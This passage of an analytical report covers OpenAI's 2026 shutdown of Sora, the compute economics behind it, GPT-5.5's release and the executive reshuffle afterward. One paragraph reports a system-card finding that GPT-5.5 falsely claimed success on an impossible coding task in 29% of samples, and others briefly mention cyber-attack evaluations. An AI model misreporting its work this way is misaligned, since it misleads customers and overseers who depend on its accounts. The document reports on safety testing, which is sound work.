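Forbes published the higher figure in late 2025, using an estimate by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, that a ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30. According to Windows Central, he assumed that each clip took about 40 minutes of chip time, for example ten minutes on four chips, and that a chip rented for just under $2 an hour, which comes to about $1.30 per clip. Forbes noted that OpenAI charged developers $1 for a ten-second clip from Sora 2 and $3 for one from the better Sora 2 Pro, which made the estimate look reasonable. These prices are weak evidence, because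 companies often sell new products below cost.

Forbes then guessed how many clips people were making, based on an estimated 4.5 million app users. At $1.30 each, $15 million a day pays for about 11.5 million clips, or 2.6 per user. This guess about usage is the least certain part of the calculation. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* warned at the time that the estimate depended on changing factors, including chip prices, the model's efficiency and the number of videos. But Bill Peebles, who led Sora, confirmed the general picture on 30 October, when he called its economics "completely unsustainable".

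One figure is a loss, which is net of revenue, while Forbes estimated the gross cost of making the clips. But Sora's reported revenue is far too small to explain a gap of $14 million a day. Zilliz, a database company, put the app's lifetime revenue at $2.1 million, or only about $12,000 a day between its launch and the March memo.

Revenue from developers could make a bigger difference if that total excludes it. A developer who paid $1 for a clip that cost OpenAI $1.30 covered about three quarters of the cost, so a modest loss on sales to developers could mean much larger spending on chips. But the $1 million may include expenses other than chips, such as salaries and content moderation, in which case Sora's compute cost less than the reported loss.

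Timing explains more of the gap. Forbes made its estimate when the app was new and popular. According to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*, monthly downloads then fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February. By the time the Journal reported the loss, Similarweb's count of users had also roughly halved.

Forbes also assumed a much larger audience than Similarweb found even at the peak. If 500,000 people each made 2.6 clips a day at $1.30 per clip, the total would be about $1.7 million a day, close to the figure from the Journal's source. The comparison is rough because Kotaku described Similarweb's numbers as daily users, who probably make more clips than the average person who has the app. If Forbes was right about the peak and use then halved, Sora would still have cost about $7 million a day in March. But the Journal's source was apparently in a position to know, and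 Forbes was working from outside the company, so $1 million to $2 million a day is more likely.

### How the $15 million became a fact

Forbes' estimate of $15 million a day is also quoted as $5 billion a year, which is the daily figure multiplied by 365 and rounded down. OpenAI cannot have spent that much on running the app, because the app was open for less than seven months. Even at a constant $15 million a day, the total would have been about $3.1 billion.

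OpenAI's accounts also make it doubtful that Sora cost $15 million a day for long. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, published figures from the company's audited statements, which the Financial Times verified. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes the cost of running its models for customers, was $7.5 billion in 2025. That averages $20.5 million a day. At $15 million, Sora would have accounted for nearly three quarters of it, in a year when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. A brief peak near $15 million remains possible, because OpenAI's daily costs were presumably above the average by the autumn and it may have recorded the cost of some free users elsewhere.

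Many writers dropped the qualifications after Sora closed. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI's Juvenile Culture* (2026) treated $15 million a day as OpenAI's actual spending. Defector treated that cost as a loss and calculated that Sora would have used up Disney's promised $1 billion in two months. The Decoder reported the Journal's figure, a loss of a million dollars a day, as a cost.

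Some of the most striking ratios come from the same mistake. Reyes (2026) wrote that Sora cost 1,304 times what it earned, which matches $15 million a day for six months divided by revenue of $2.1 million. Zilliz got 214 to 1 by dividing one month's cost at the peak rate by Sora's lifetime revenue. At $1 million a day and the same revenue, the ratio would be about 80 to 1.

### Sora's share of OpenAI's compute

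The best available figure for OpenAI's total spending on compute comes from Greg Brockman's testimony on 5 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). In 2017 it had spent about $30 million. Fifty billion dollars a year is about $137 million a day, so $1 million a day is about 0.7% of the total and $15 million a day is about 11%.

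OpenAI probably spent less on compute in March than its monthly average for the year, because it was expanding quickly. In February it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year* (The Standard, 2026). A July presentation put the total at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), but the presentation also mentions infrastructure, so its figure may cover more. Either total requires OpenAI to spend far more in later years than in 2026, and its spending was probably already rising from month to month.

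OpenAI's first-quarter results give a rough upper limit for the March figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports an operating loss of $9.3 billion on that revenue, so total operating costs were $15 billion. Excluding $2.3 billion of stock-based pay leaves $12.7 billion, or $141 million a day. The adjusted loss in The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* leads to the same total. The $141 million also covered cash salaries, marketing and other expenses, so compute must have cost less than that on an average day in the quarter, perhaps around $100 million.

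The Sora app used chips only for inference, so it is also useful to compare it with OpenAI's inference costs alone. OpenAI's gross margin in the quarter was 39%, so the direct cost of serving customers was 61% of revenue, or about $39 million a day. Sacra reported a projection of $14.1 billion in inference costs for 2026, which is also about $39 million a day.

| Compared with | Daily total | Share at $1 million | Share at $15 million |
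|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, 2026 average | $137 million | 0.7% | 11% |
| All compute, if lower in March | $100 million | 1% | 15% |
| Serving customers, first quarter | $39 million | 2.6% | 39% |

Sora's share of inference was therefore several times its share of all compute. At $2 million a day, the top of the likely range, Sora would have accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's spending on serving customers. A 39% share is hard to believe for an app with fewer than 500,000 users, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users.

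### From dollars to chips

A daily cost can be converted into a number of chips by dividing it by the price of renting one chip for a day:

N = C / (24p)

Here N is the number of chips, C is the daily cost in dollars and p is the hourly rental price of one chip. At $2.50 an hour, a chip costs $60 a day, so $1 million a day rents about 16,700 chips and $15 million a day rents 250,000.

A rental price is a suitable way to value OpenAI's computing capacity because the company owns very little of its hardware. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's capital spending in the first quarter was only $46 million. The company had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent data centers and chips.

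The right price depends on the type of chip, and nobody has reported which type Sora used. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing capacity, tracked one-year contracts for the H100, an older Nvidia chip that is still widely used. The price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nvidia's newer B200 cost about the same in early March, at $2.31, but reached $4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist. That was a short-term rental price, which can swing much more than prices in the long contracts that big AI companies usually sign.

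| Price per chip-hour | Example | Chips for $1 million a day | Chips for $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | H100, October 2025 | 24,500 | 368,000 |
| $2.35 | H100, March 2026 | 17,700 | 266,000 |
| $2.50 | Round figure | 16,700 | 250,000 |
| $4.95 | B200, April 2026 | 8,400 | 126,000 |

A price of $2.50 is reasonable for March, though a little high for an H100 and too low for the newest chips a month later. Prices had still not settled by November 2026, when Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reported a median advertised price of $5.45 for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for a group that includes the H100 and some weaker models. At a higher price, the same money rents fewer chips but not necessarily less computing, since a B200 can do more work in an hour than an H100. The estimate of 17,000 to 33,000 is therefore safest to read as a number of H100s or their equivalent.

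A different price applies to Forbes' figure because Mathivanan had already assumed one. Making 11.5 million clips a day, at 40 minutes of chip time each, would keep about 320,000 chips busy around the clock. In practice, OpenAI would have needed more, because people make more videos in the evening than early in the morning.

Electricity provides a separate check on these numbers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, disclosed in January that the company's computing capacity reached about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. By SemiAnalysis's figures, 50 megawatts powers about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so 1.9 gigawatts would power around 900,000.

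Sora's 16,700 chips would then be a little under 2% of OpenAI's total, and 250,000 chips would be more than a quarter. Both shares are probably too high for March, because OpenAI had added capacity since December and older chips each draw less power, so the same electricity can run more of them. Even so, by this check the 0.7% from Brockman's testimony may be somewhat low.

### What the estimate leaves out

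The calculation covers only the clips that people were making in March. It omits the new video model that OpenAI decided not to train, whose cost the Journal did not report. A hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips for 60 days would have cost $36 million at $2.50 per chip per hour, and would have used more than half as many chips as the app did at $1 million a day. The real run could have been several times larger. Researchers also use chips for experiments before the final run starts, which adds to the expense.

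These figures also leave out the video feature planned for ChatGPT, which could have become the biggest user of chips. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or nine million people, had each made one clip a week at $1.30 a clip, the feature would have added about $1.7 million a day to OpenAI's future costs, as much as the app was probably costing in March.

Closing Sora also freed engineers who had been maintaining an app and a developer interface, and managers who had been negotiating with studios. A count of chips doesn't include their time. Good engineers were scarce too, but none of the reports includes the number of people who worked on Sora or the number who moved to coding products.

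Other omissions make the estimate too high. It doesn't account for the chips the researchers kept or for the developer interface, which stayed open after April. The closure also may not have saved any money, because OpenAI had committed to renting most of its capacity for years and would keep paying for the same chips whichever product used them.

### Why 1% or 2% was worth having

Axios reported in March that Sora was consuming "significant compute". Its share was only 1% or 2% of the total, but OpenAI could not easily have rented the same number of chips elsewhere. SemiAnalysis found that by March it was becoming impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time. Half the providers it asked for just 64 chips of the older types were sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. AI companies could still sign long contracts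 for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, but those take time to build. Sora's 16,700 chips were equivalent to about two thirds of a 50-megawatt cluster, and they were already installed.

OpenAI could also earn much more by using the chips elsewhere. In the first quarter, it took in about $1.64 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At the same rate, $1 million a day of capacity freed from Sora would bring in about $600 million a year in revenue, compared with around $4 million a year from Sora at the rate Zilliz's total implies. This assumes that enough customers were waiting and would pay as much as existing ones, which is uncertain. An OpenAI spokeswoman gave Jin and Toonkel a similar reason, saying that the company was ruthless about putting compute where it would produce the most long-term economic value.

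## What Spud needed the capacity for and what it became

OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, thirty days after the March memo and three days before the Sora app closed. Most of the chips that had generated Sora's clips therefore became available too late to help finish the model, though OpenAI could still use them to run it for customers.

### The work left after pretraining

When Altman wrote to staff, Spud still had to go through post-training and safety tests, and OpenAI then had to run it for ChatGPT, Codex and business customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests of two checkpoints, or saved versions of the unfinished model, from 2 to 9 April. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran the tests, and both checkpoints consistently refused to give detailed practical help with high-risk requests.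 A raw base model doesn't do that reliably, so OpenAI must have done a good deal of post-training by then.

The tests began only nine days after the memo. Altman had told staff that pretraining was complete, but it may have ended earlier, and reinforcement learning was probably already under way. That would explain both the early tests and how OpenAI could release a new base model within a month. The release came so quickly that some outside observers at first doubted GPT-5.5 was Spud.

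Safety testing also needs chips, but not many. The UK's AI Security Institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, in each attempt to break into a simulated network. At $30 per million tokens, OpenAI's standard price to developers for GPT-5.5's output, one attempt would cost at most $3,000. Three hundred attempts would cost less than Sora was reportedly losing in a day. Reinforcement learning uses far more computing capacity, but the amount used for Spud is not public.

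Spud's need for inference capacity was open-ended, and inference had probably influenced its design well before the memo. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI used to concentrate on pretraining and think less about the cost of running the trained model. Over the previous two years it had begun to balance these concerns, because a model has to run many times during reinforcement learning and then again to serve customers. As a result, he said, "you don't necessarily go as big as you possibly could". A larger Spud might have been more capable, but each answer would have taken more chip time.

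### The uses that OpenAI and reporters named

The more specific accounts of how Sora's chips would be used name products, and none of the main accounts mentions post-training or safety testing. Jin and Toonkel's report in the Journal mentioned coding and enterprise tools, and The Decoder's summary of it added agents. *OpenAI just killed Sora as company readies IPO and new 'Spud' model*, in Tom's Guide, quoted an earlier Journal report that referred to "so-called productivity tools". In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, Tangermann wrote that an OpenAI spokesperson had told the Journal that being disciplined about compute would help the company serve "enterprises and developers".

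These products are probably the "other priorities" that The Decoder listed next to Spud in its account of the memo. OpenAI meant to run them on Spud, so they were hardly separate from it. A chip that OpenAI moved from Sora to Codex in May very likely ran Spud afterward.

OpenAI was less specific in public. The part of its statement quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre does not name any model or product that would benefit.

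### Why OpenAI put language models ahead of video

Brockman gave the fullest technical explanation in his interview with Kantrowitz, after OpenAI announced Sora's closure but before it released Spud. He said the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, OpenAI's main line of language models. GPT models produce an answer one piece at a time, while Brockman associated video with diffusion models, which start from random noise. OpenAI builds the two so differently that much of the work that improves one does little for the other, and Brockman said sustaining both was very hard with limited compute.

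Brockman said OpenAI kept image generation because ChatGPT's image generator, like its speech, is built on the GPT architecture. A better base model can therefore improve pictures and conversation as well as code. OpenAI was choosing between architectures, so it could keep a popular consumer feature if that feature was built on GPT.

The choice also depended on Brockman's prediction that text models would lead to AGI. He said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far they could go. As evidence, he said that an OpenAI model had taken 12 hours to solve a problem a physicist had been working on for some time, and that new models in December 2025 had raised the share of a person's tasks that AI could do from about 20% to about 80%. The percentages are his impression, and neither example compares text models with video models. Some researchers think an AI needs to learn how the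 physical world behaves from video or direct experience, and Brockman's examples don't rule that out. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman said "absolutely, yes". OpenAI did continue a smaller effort on the other approach by moving Sora's researchers to robotics.

Video was expensive to keep because its architecture was different, but a company with enough chips could run both branches. OpenAI had to choose because it was short of compute. Brockman told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the "most intense internal conversations" at OpenAI were about who got compute. He told Kantrowitz the decision was about "sequencing and timing", which left room for the return to video that The Information reported OpenAI was planning in October.

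Brockman expected Spud to solve harder problems, work on them for longer and need less explanation from its users. He also expected some people not to notice much difference, because a smarter model doesn't help with tasks that existing models already do well. He called Spud "just one step along the way" and said that, by his own definition, OpenAI was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI.

### Spud's release as GPT-5.5

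OpenAI's announcement and system card use the model's public name, GPT-5.5. The best confirmation that this model was Spud is Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026), recorded on the day of the release, in which Kantrowitz asked Brockman to confirm this and he answered "Yes". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) also identified GPT-5.5 as Spud. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* fits Brockman's earlier description of Spud as a new base.

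Paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got the model first. Developers got it a day later because serving them required different safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Developers pay $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which Kantrowitz put at double the price of GPT-5.4. OpenAI said the new model needed "significantly fewer tokens" for the same Codex tasks, but a developer would pay less per task only if token use fell by more than half.

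OpenAI published these results alongside those of its previous model and a competitor from Anthropic:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complex tasks on a command line | 82.7% | 75.1% | 69.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix real software problems from GitHub | 58.6% | 57.7% | 64.3% |
| GDPval | Knowledge work from 44 occupations | 84.9% | 83.0% | 80.3% |
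| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer | 78.7% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 35.4% | 27.1% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.5 gained about eight points on the command-line and mathematics tests but less than one on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude stayed well ahead. Some of these gains look small for a model that drew on two years of research, especially as GPT-5.4 was only six weeks old, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. One possible reason is that OpenAI had had more time to refine its older base models. Before the release, Brockman told Kantrowitz that Spud would come out as an early version and that OpenAI would then do much more of each training step.

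An internal version of GPT-5.5 also helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some kind of order is bound to appear in it. The proof was later checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

Outside reviewers liked the model, with reservations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called it a solid improvement that could compete with Claude Opus for many purposes. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported that the model led important benchmarks but had trouble recognizing gaps in its knowledge.

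The safety results in the system card point to a related weakness. When Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely reported success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. This matters because OpenAI was selling the product as able to work for long periods with little supervision, and a customer who isn't watching depends on the model's account of what it did.

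OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's biological, chemical and cybersecurity abilities "High", the second-highest level in its risk framework, as it had with GPT-5.4. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and the simulated network had no active defenses.

### How much of Sora's capacity could have moved in time

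By the day of Spud's release, OpenAI could have reassigned only the chips it had planned to use for Sora's cancelled projects and any left idle as people stopped making clips. The rest of the app's chips became available on 26 April, two days after developers got access to GPT-5.5. The timing was useful because more customers were starting to use the new model.

GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest main model until 9 July, so the Sora app's chips could run it for about ten weeks before a successor arrived. Sora's developer interface was due to stay open until 24 September, so its chips would mainly help run later models.

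The type of chip may also have limited the transfer. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, which connect 72 chips in one rack so they can work together on a single large model. Which chips Sora used is unknown, but if they were older, GPT-5.5 may not have run efficiently on them. OpenAI could still have moved older models onto Sora's chips to free the newer racks for GPT-5.5, but that would have taken extra work.

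OpenAI may have gained more capacity from better software than from closing Sora. Its engineers had been splitting the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks. Codex analyzed weeks of customer traffic and wrote a more flexible method that sped up token generation by over 20%. Sora probably accounted for no more than about 5% of what OpenAI spent on serving customers. If GPT-5.5 came to use a quarter of the chips that served customers, a 20% gain on those chips would match Sora's share.

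This makes it hard to argue that Spud needed Sora's chips to launch. The closure could still help, since OpenAI could use both gains at once, but it mattered more for how many people could use the model, and how heavily, in the following months than for the launch itself.

### The superapp

OpenAI planned to combine its main desktop products in the superapp. Simo told staff in March that the company had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks", according to The Keyword, which quoted the Journal. Brockman would oversee the change to the products. MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI would first extend the Codex app to office work beyond coding and then merge ChatGPT and the Atlas browser into the superapp. ChatGPT's mobile app would stay as it was. The Journal's report gave no launch date.

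Codex came first because much of what it does has little to do with code. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the app combined an agent that can write software with a general "harness". A harness is the software around a model that gives it files and other context, lets it use tools, and feeds the results back so that it can decide what to do next. The same harness can connect a model to a spreadsheet or an email account. OpenAI had built several slightly different versions for different products and wanted just one. Brockman considered this shared harness more important than the app itself, which he called the tip of an iceberg.

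OpenAI has had no separate line of coding models since GPT-5.4, according to the company's Romain Huet (quoted in Willison, 2026). This made it easier to move compute between products, because a chip running GPT-5.5 could handle either ChatGPT or coding requests. To make Sora clips on the same chip, OpenAI would have had to load a different model.

Making Codex useful to everyone was harder. Brockman admitted that people who weren't software engineers found it difficult to use, partly because they ran into error messages that only a developer would understand. Within OpenAI, though, more than 85% of staff were using Codex every week by the time GPT-5.5 came out, including people in finance and marketing. Brockman told Kim that Codex was "becoming the super app".

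He had told Kantrowitz that he expected OpenAI to ship the complete vision "over the next couple of months", but it took about three. On 9 July, OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. In practice, Codex replaced the old app. PPC Land reported that an update turned existing users' Codex app into the new ChatGPT, while OpenAI renamed the earlier desktop program ChatGPT Classic.

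OpenAI announced the end of Atlas the same day. The browser had come out in October 2025, and OpenAI gave users until 9 August to save their bookmarks and other data, according to its help page. Atlas's ability to carry out tasks on websites moved into the new desktop app, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). Unlike Sora's closure, this probably freed few AI chips, because a browser does most of its ordinary work on the user's computer and people could still use the app for tasks that needed a model.

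TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* noted that OpenAI had not explicitly called the new program the superapp. But the program combined the three products in the March plan, so the plan had largely succeeded. The Decoder had suggested in March that Spud might be the superapp's foundation, but the combined app didn't launch on Spud. By then OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-5.6, which it released on the same day. Spud had earlier run Codex while OpenAI was turning Codex into a more general tool.

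### Whether Altman's forecasts came true

Altman was right when he told staff to expect the model in "a few weeks", as it took a little over four. He was also right that it would be "very strong", judging by the test results and reviews, though it was not the best at everything.

There is no good evidence that GPT-5.5 did "really accelerate the economy". OpenAI's announcement describes time saved by individual teams. Its finance staff used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before, and an employee saved five to ten hours a week by automating weekly business reports. OpenAI chose these examples itself, and it credits the tax work to Codex without saying which model Codex used. Some of that work may well predate GPT-5.5.

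GDPval comes closest to measuring economic usefulness, because its tasks imitate the work of real occupations. GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor on it by 1.9 percentage points, which doesn't suggest a sudden change in how much work AI could do. GDPval's tasks are also well specified, whereas much of the effort in an ordinary job goes into finding out what somebody wants.

Customers wanted more of OpenAI's products. A week after the release, Friar described "a vertical wall of demand" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), while answering concerns that the company had missed internal targets. OpenAI declined to give revenue figures. Even very high sales would not show that customers were producing more, because a business can spend more on AI and less on something else without increasing its output.

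Altman's forecast would be very difficult to test for this one model. Economists would have to show that output grew faster than it otherwise would have, then separate the effect of GPT-5.5 from the effects of Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's other models. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest main model for only 11 weeks, and many companies take longer to change how they work. When Kantrowitz asked about the forecast, Brockman replied that "it's really not about any one model". That claim is more defensible than the memo's, but it gives no reason to credit Spud in particular.

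### The models that followed

GPT-5.6 came in three versions, named Luna, Terra and Sol in order of increasing ability. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of partners, then released it widely on 9 July. Platformer reported that Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called Sol "a big step up from GPT-5.5", particularly for complex work with data. OpenAI rated all three versions "High" for cybersecurity risk and for biological and chemical risk, as it had rated Spud.

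Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a beginning point" on the day it came out. Later models may have used the same base with more post-training, but it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 did. By October OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6, and its index of safety reports, *Deployment safety*, lists models called Astra, Sol and Luna. According to a MacRumors headline, GPT-6.2 Sol reached ChatGPT's main chat tab on 23 November, exactly seven months after Spud's release.

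## What happened to AGI Deployment after April 2026

Simo, who led AGI Deployment, went on medical leave on 3 April 2026, ten days after the organization got its name, and did not return to the job. Brockman took over OpenAI's products, a changing group of executives divided responsibility for the business side, and nobody inherited Simo's title. By the autumn the name "AGI Deployment" seems to have fallen out of use, though OpenAI is not known to have formally withdrawn it.

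| Date in 2026 | Who ran product | Who ran business and operations | Use of the name "AGI Deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Simo | Simo | New name of Simo's organization |
| 3 April | Brockman, covering for Simo | Kwon, Friar and Dresser | Simo's organization and title |
| 15 May | Brockman, officially | Kwon, Friar and Dresser | Simo's title |
| 9 July | Brockman | Friar and Kwon, with Dresser still running revenue | Simo's title in some reports, "Applications" in others |
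| August | Brockman | Friar and Kwon, with Dali Rajic replacing Dresser | Simo's former title in some reports |

### April: covering for Simo

Simo told staff that she needed "several weeks" away because of a relapse of a chronic illness. According to Axios, which saw the memo, Brockman would run the product organization in the meantime, while Kwon, Friar and Dresser would share oversight of business and operations.

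The same memo contained changes unrelated to Simo's health. Lightcap stepped down as chief operating officer to work on special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms, and would now report directly to Altman. Simo wrote that Lightcap was the company's "go-to for complex deals" and could now spend all his time on them. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down to recover from cancer, and Gary Briggs, Meta's former chief marketing officer, filled in.

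AGI Deployment lost its leader, chief operating officer and marketing chief at about the same time. Dresser took over most of Lightcap's work while remaining chief revenue officer.

Three more executives, Peebles, Weil and Narayanan, announced their departures that month, according to Fortune (2026). Only Narayanan clearly came from Simo's side of the company, since the other two had been working in research.

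### May: a single product team

The temporary arrangement for product lasted six weeks, until Brockman officially took charge of product strategy on 15 May. He told staff in a memo that OpenAI was consolidating its product work "to win across both consumer and enterprise", according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, which relied on a report in Wired. In the "agentic future" he had in mind, AI systems carry out whole tasks for people as well as answering their questions.

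Brockman divided the product organization into four groups. Tokenfeed, summarizing an article in The Verge, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* give much the same list:

- **Core product and platform:** Thibault Sottiaux, who had led engineering for Codex
- **Enterprise:** Nick Turley, who had led ChatGPT
- **Consumer:** Ashley Alexander, who had run health products
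- **Infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth:** Vijaye Raji

Sottiaux's group was the most important because it combined ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API in one team. Sottiaux, the head of Codex, now ran ChatGPT too, and ChatGPT's former head moved to business customers. Both appointments fit the priorities Simo had set out in March.

A June profile of Sottiaux, *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet* (2026), said that he reported directly to Brockman and would combine ChatGPT and Codex into the superapp. It also said that OpenAI had closed a separate AI platform for scientists, along with Sora, to make the superapp possible.

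Accounts are less clear on whether Brockman also gained control of the business side in May. AIChief wrote that his role had grown to include the company's "scaling" arm. Parekh, summarizing a later article in The Verge, described this arm as "virtually every part of the commercial operation". But Brockman was already running scaling in 2025, when the word meant building computing infrastructure. Either the company had changed how it used the word, or these summaries treated an old responsibility as a new one. Dresser still ran revenue, so Brockman probably gained formal control only of product in May.

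OpenAI said that Simo had worked on the reorganization with Brockman, its president, and that it expected her back. The Decoder still called her CEO for AGI Deployment, as did the profile of Sottiaux a month later. By then, though, Brockman was in charge of product. If Simo had returned, she would have had to take product back from him or accept a smaller job than the one she had left.

### July: Simo's job is divided

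On 9 July, Simo announced that she would give up her full-time role and become a part-time adviser, because her recovery would take much longer than she had expected.

Bloomberg, citing an internal memo, reported that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would divide Fidji Simo's product and business responsibilities. Reuters repeated this but could not immediately verify it. According to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), CNBC's unnamed sources said OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement. CNBC called Brockman the company's "new second-in-command", a position previously associated with Simo.

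Dresser had been sharing Simo's business duties since April, but she was missing from Bloomberg's list and lost her job a month later. The omission may mean only that she already had a large department of her own and was not getting more work.

The teams and most of their work continued, but after July the organization that Altman had renamed in March no longer had a single head. No one below him is known to have formally led products, sales, marketing and finance together.

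Simo may have kept more influence than a part-time adviser normally would. Two people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that she still spoke to staff almost every day, according to 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's August report. One person familiar with the company's internal politics said she was still directing things from behind the scenes. OpenAI replied that she was carrying out her advisory role as planned. These accounts are compatible, since an adviser can talk to staff every day without authority to make decisions.

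### August: Lightcap and Dresser leave

Lightcap announced in the second week of August that he was leaving OpenAI. He had been out of the chief operating officer's job for four months, so his departure had little effect on daily operations. Dresser's departure the same week mattered more. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that her successor would be Dali Rajic, formerly president and chief operating officer of Wiz, Google's cybersecurity company.

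Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision to leave", but in November The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman had called her in August to say her time at the company was ending. Executives often describe a forced departure as their own choice, so The Information's version is plausible. That version also suggests that Brockman had authority over sales by August, however Simo's duties were formally divided in July.

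Sales figures explain at most part of the change. OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers (the current rate projected over a full year) rose 32% from June to July, but the company remained well behind Anthropic, its main competitor. Parekh put OpenAI's total annualized revenue in August at just over $40 billion, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic. According to Axios, Dresser had helped OpenAI catch up, and the company hired Rajic to speed up that growth.

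The sales department had already lost another leader in June, when Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left five months after rejoining the company. After Dresser's exit, only Friar and Kwon remained in place of the three executives who had taken over business and operations in April.

By late August, both the product and infrastructure teams reported to Brockman. *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, includes Sottiaux's remark that everyone at OpenAI ultimately reports to Greg. Sottiaux was speaking loosely, because Altman was still chief executive and Chen had been running research, but the remark reflects how much Brockman's role had grown.

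### How much the leave explains

OpenAI needed someone else to run product in April because Simo was ill, but her illness doesn't explain why the company then combined its product teams. The superapp plan, which already put Brockman in charge of the product changes, predated her leave, so some version of the May reorganization would probably have happened even if she had been at work. Sottiaux and Turley might then have continued to work under her, with Brockman directing only the move to a combined app.

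According to AIChief, some of the May changes built on the cover arranged for Simo in April, while others were part of a shift towards coding and business customers before a stock-market listing. Brockman's formal appointment belongs mostly to the first group and the single product team to the second.

The July changes also had two causes. Simo gave her health as the reason for stepping down, and there is no good evidence of another reason. The second cause was OpenAI's decision about how to replace her. In 2025 it had looked for one executive to run the whole organization, but this time it chose to divide the job, which was easier because other people had been doing the work for three months.

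The August departures had little direct connection to the leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributed the summer's personnel changes mainly to strategy, and one source called them a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. But the Financial Times' sources described executives competing for Altman's attention, and said Brockman was using the gaps left by departing colleagues to expand his influence. OpenAI said the departures were part of streamlining before its listing.

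Both explanations could be right. Brockman may have wanted both to simplify the company and to run more of it. The unnamed sources in each report may have had an interest in how the departures looked, and performance is a convenient explanation for the people who remain. The Financial Times counted nearly six reorganizations at OpenAI between January and mid-August, which suggests that the company was not following a settled plan. OpenAI told the newspaper that it moved unusually fast and was not afraid to change its structure.

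Brockman told reporters in July that he had focused the previous year on computing capacity and building models, and that he was now focused on what he called the "compute-powered economy". Simo's leave made that change easier, because the products and customers were her responsibility.

### What became of the title and the name

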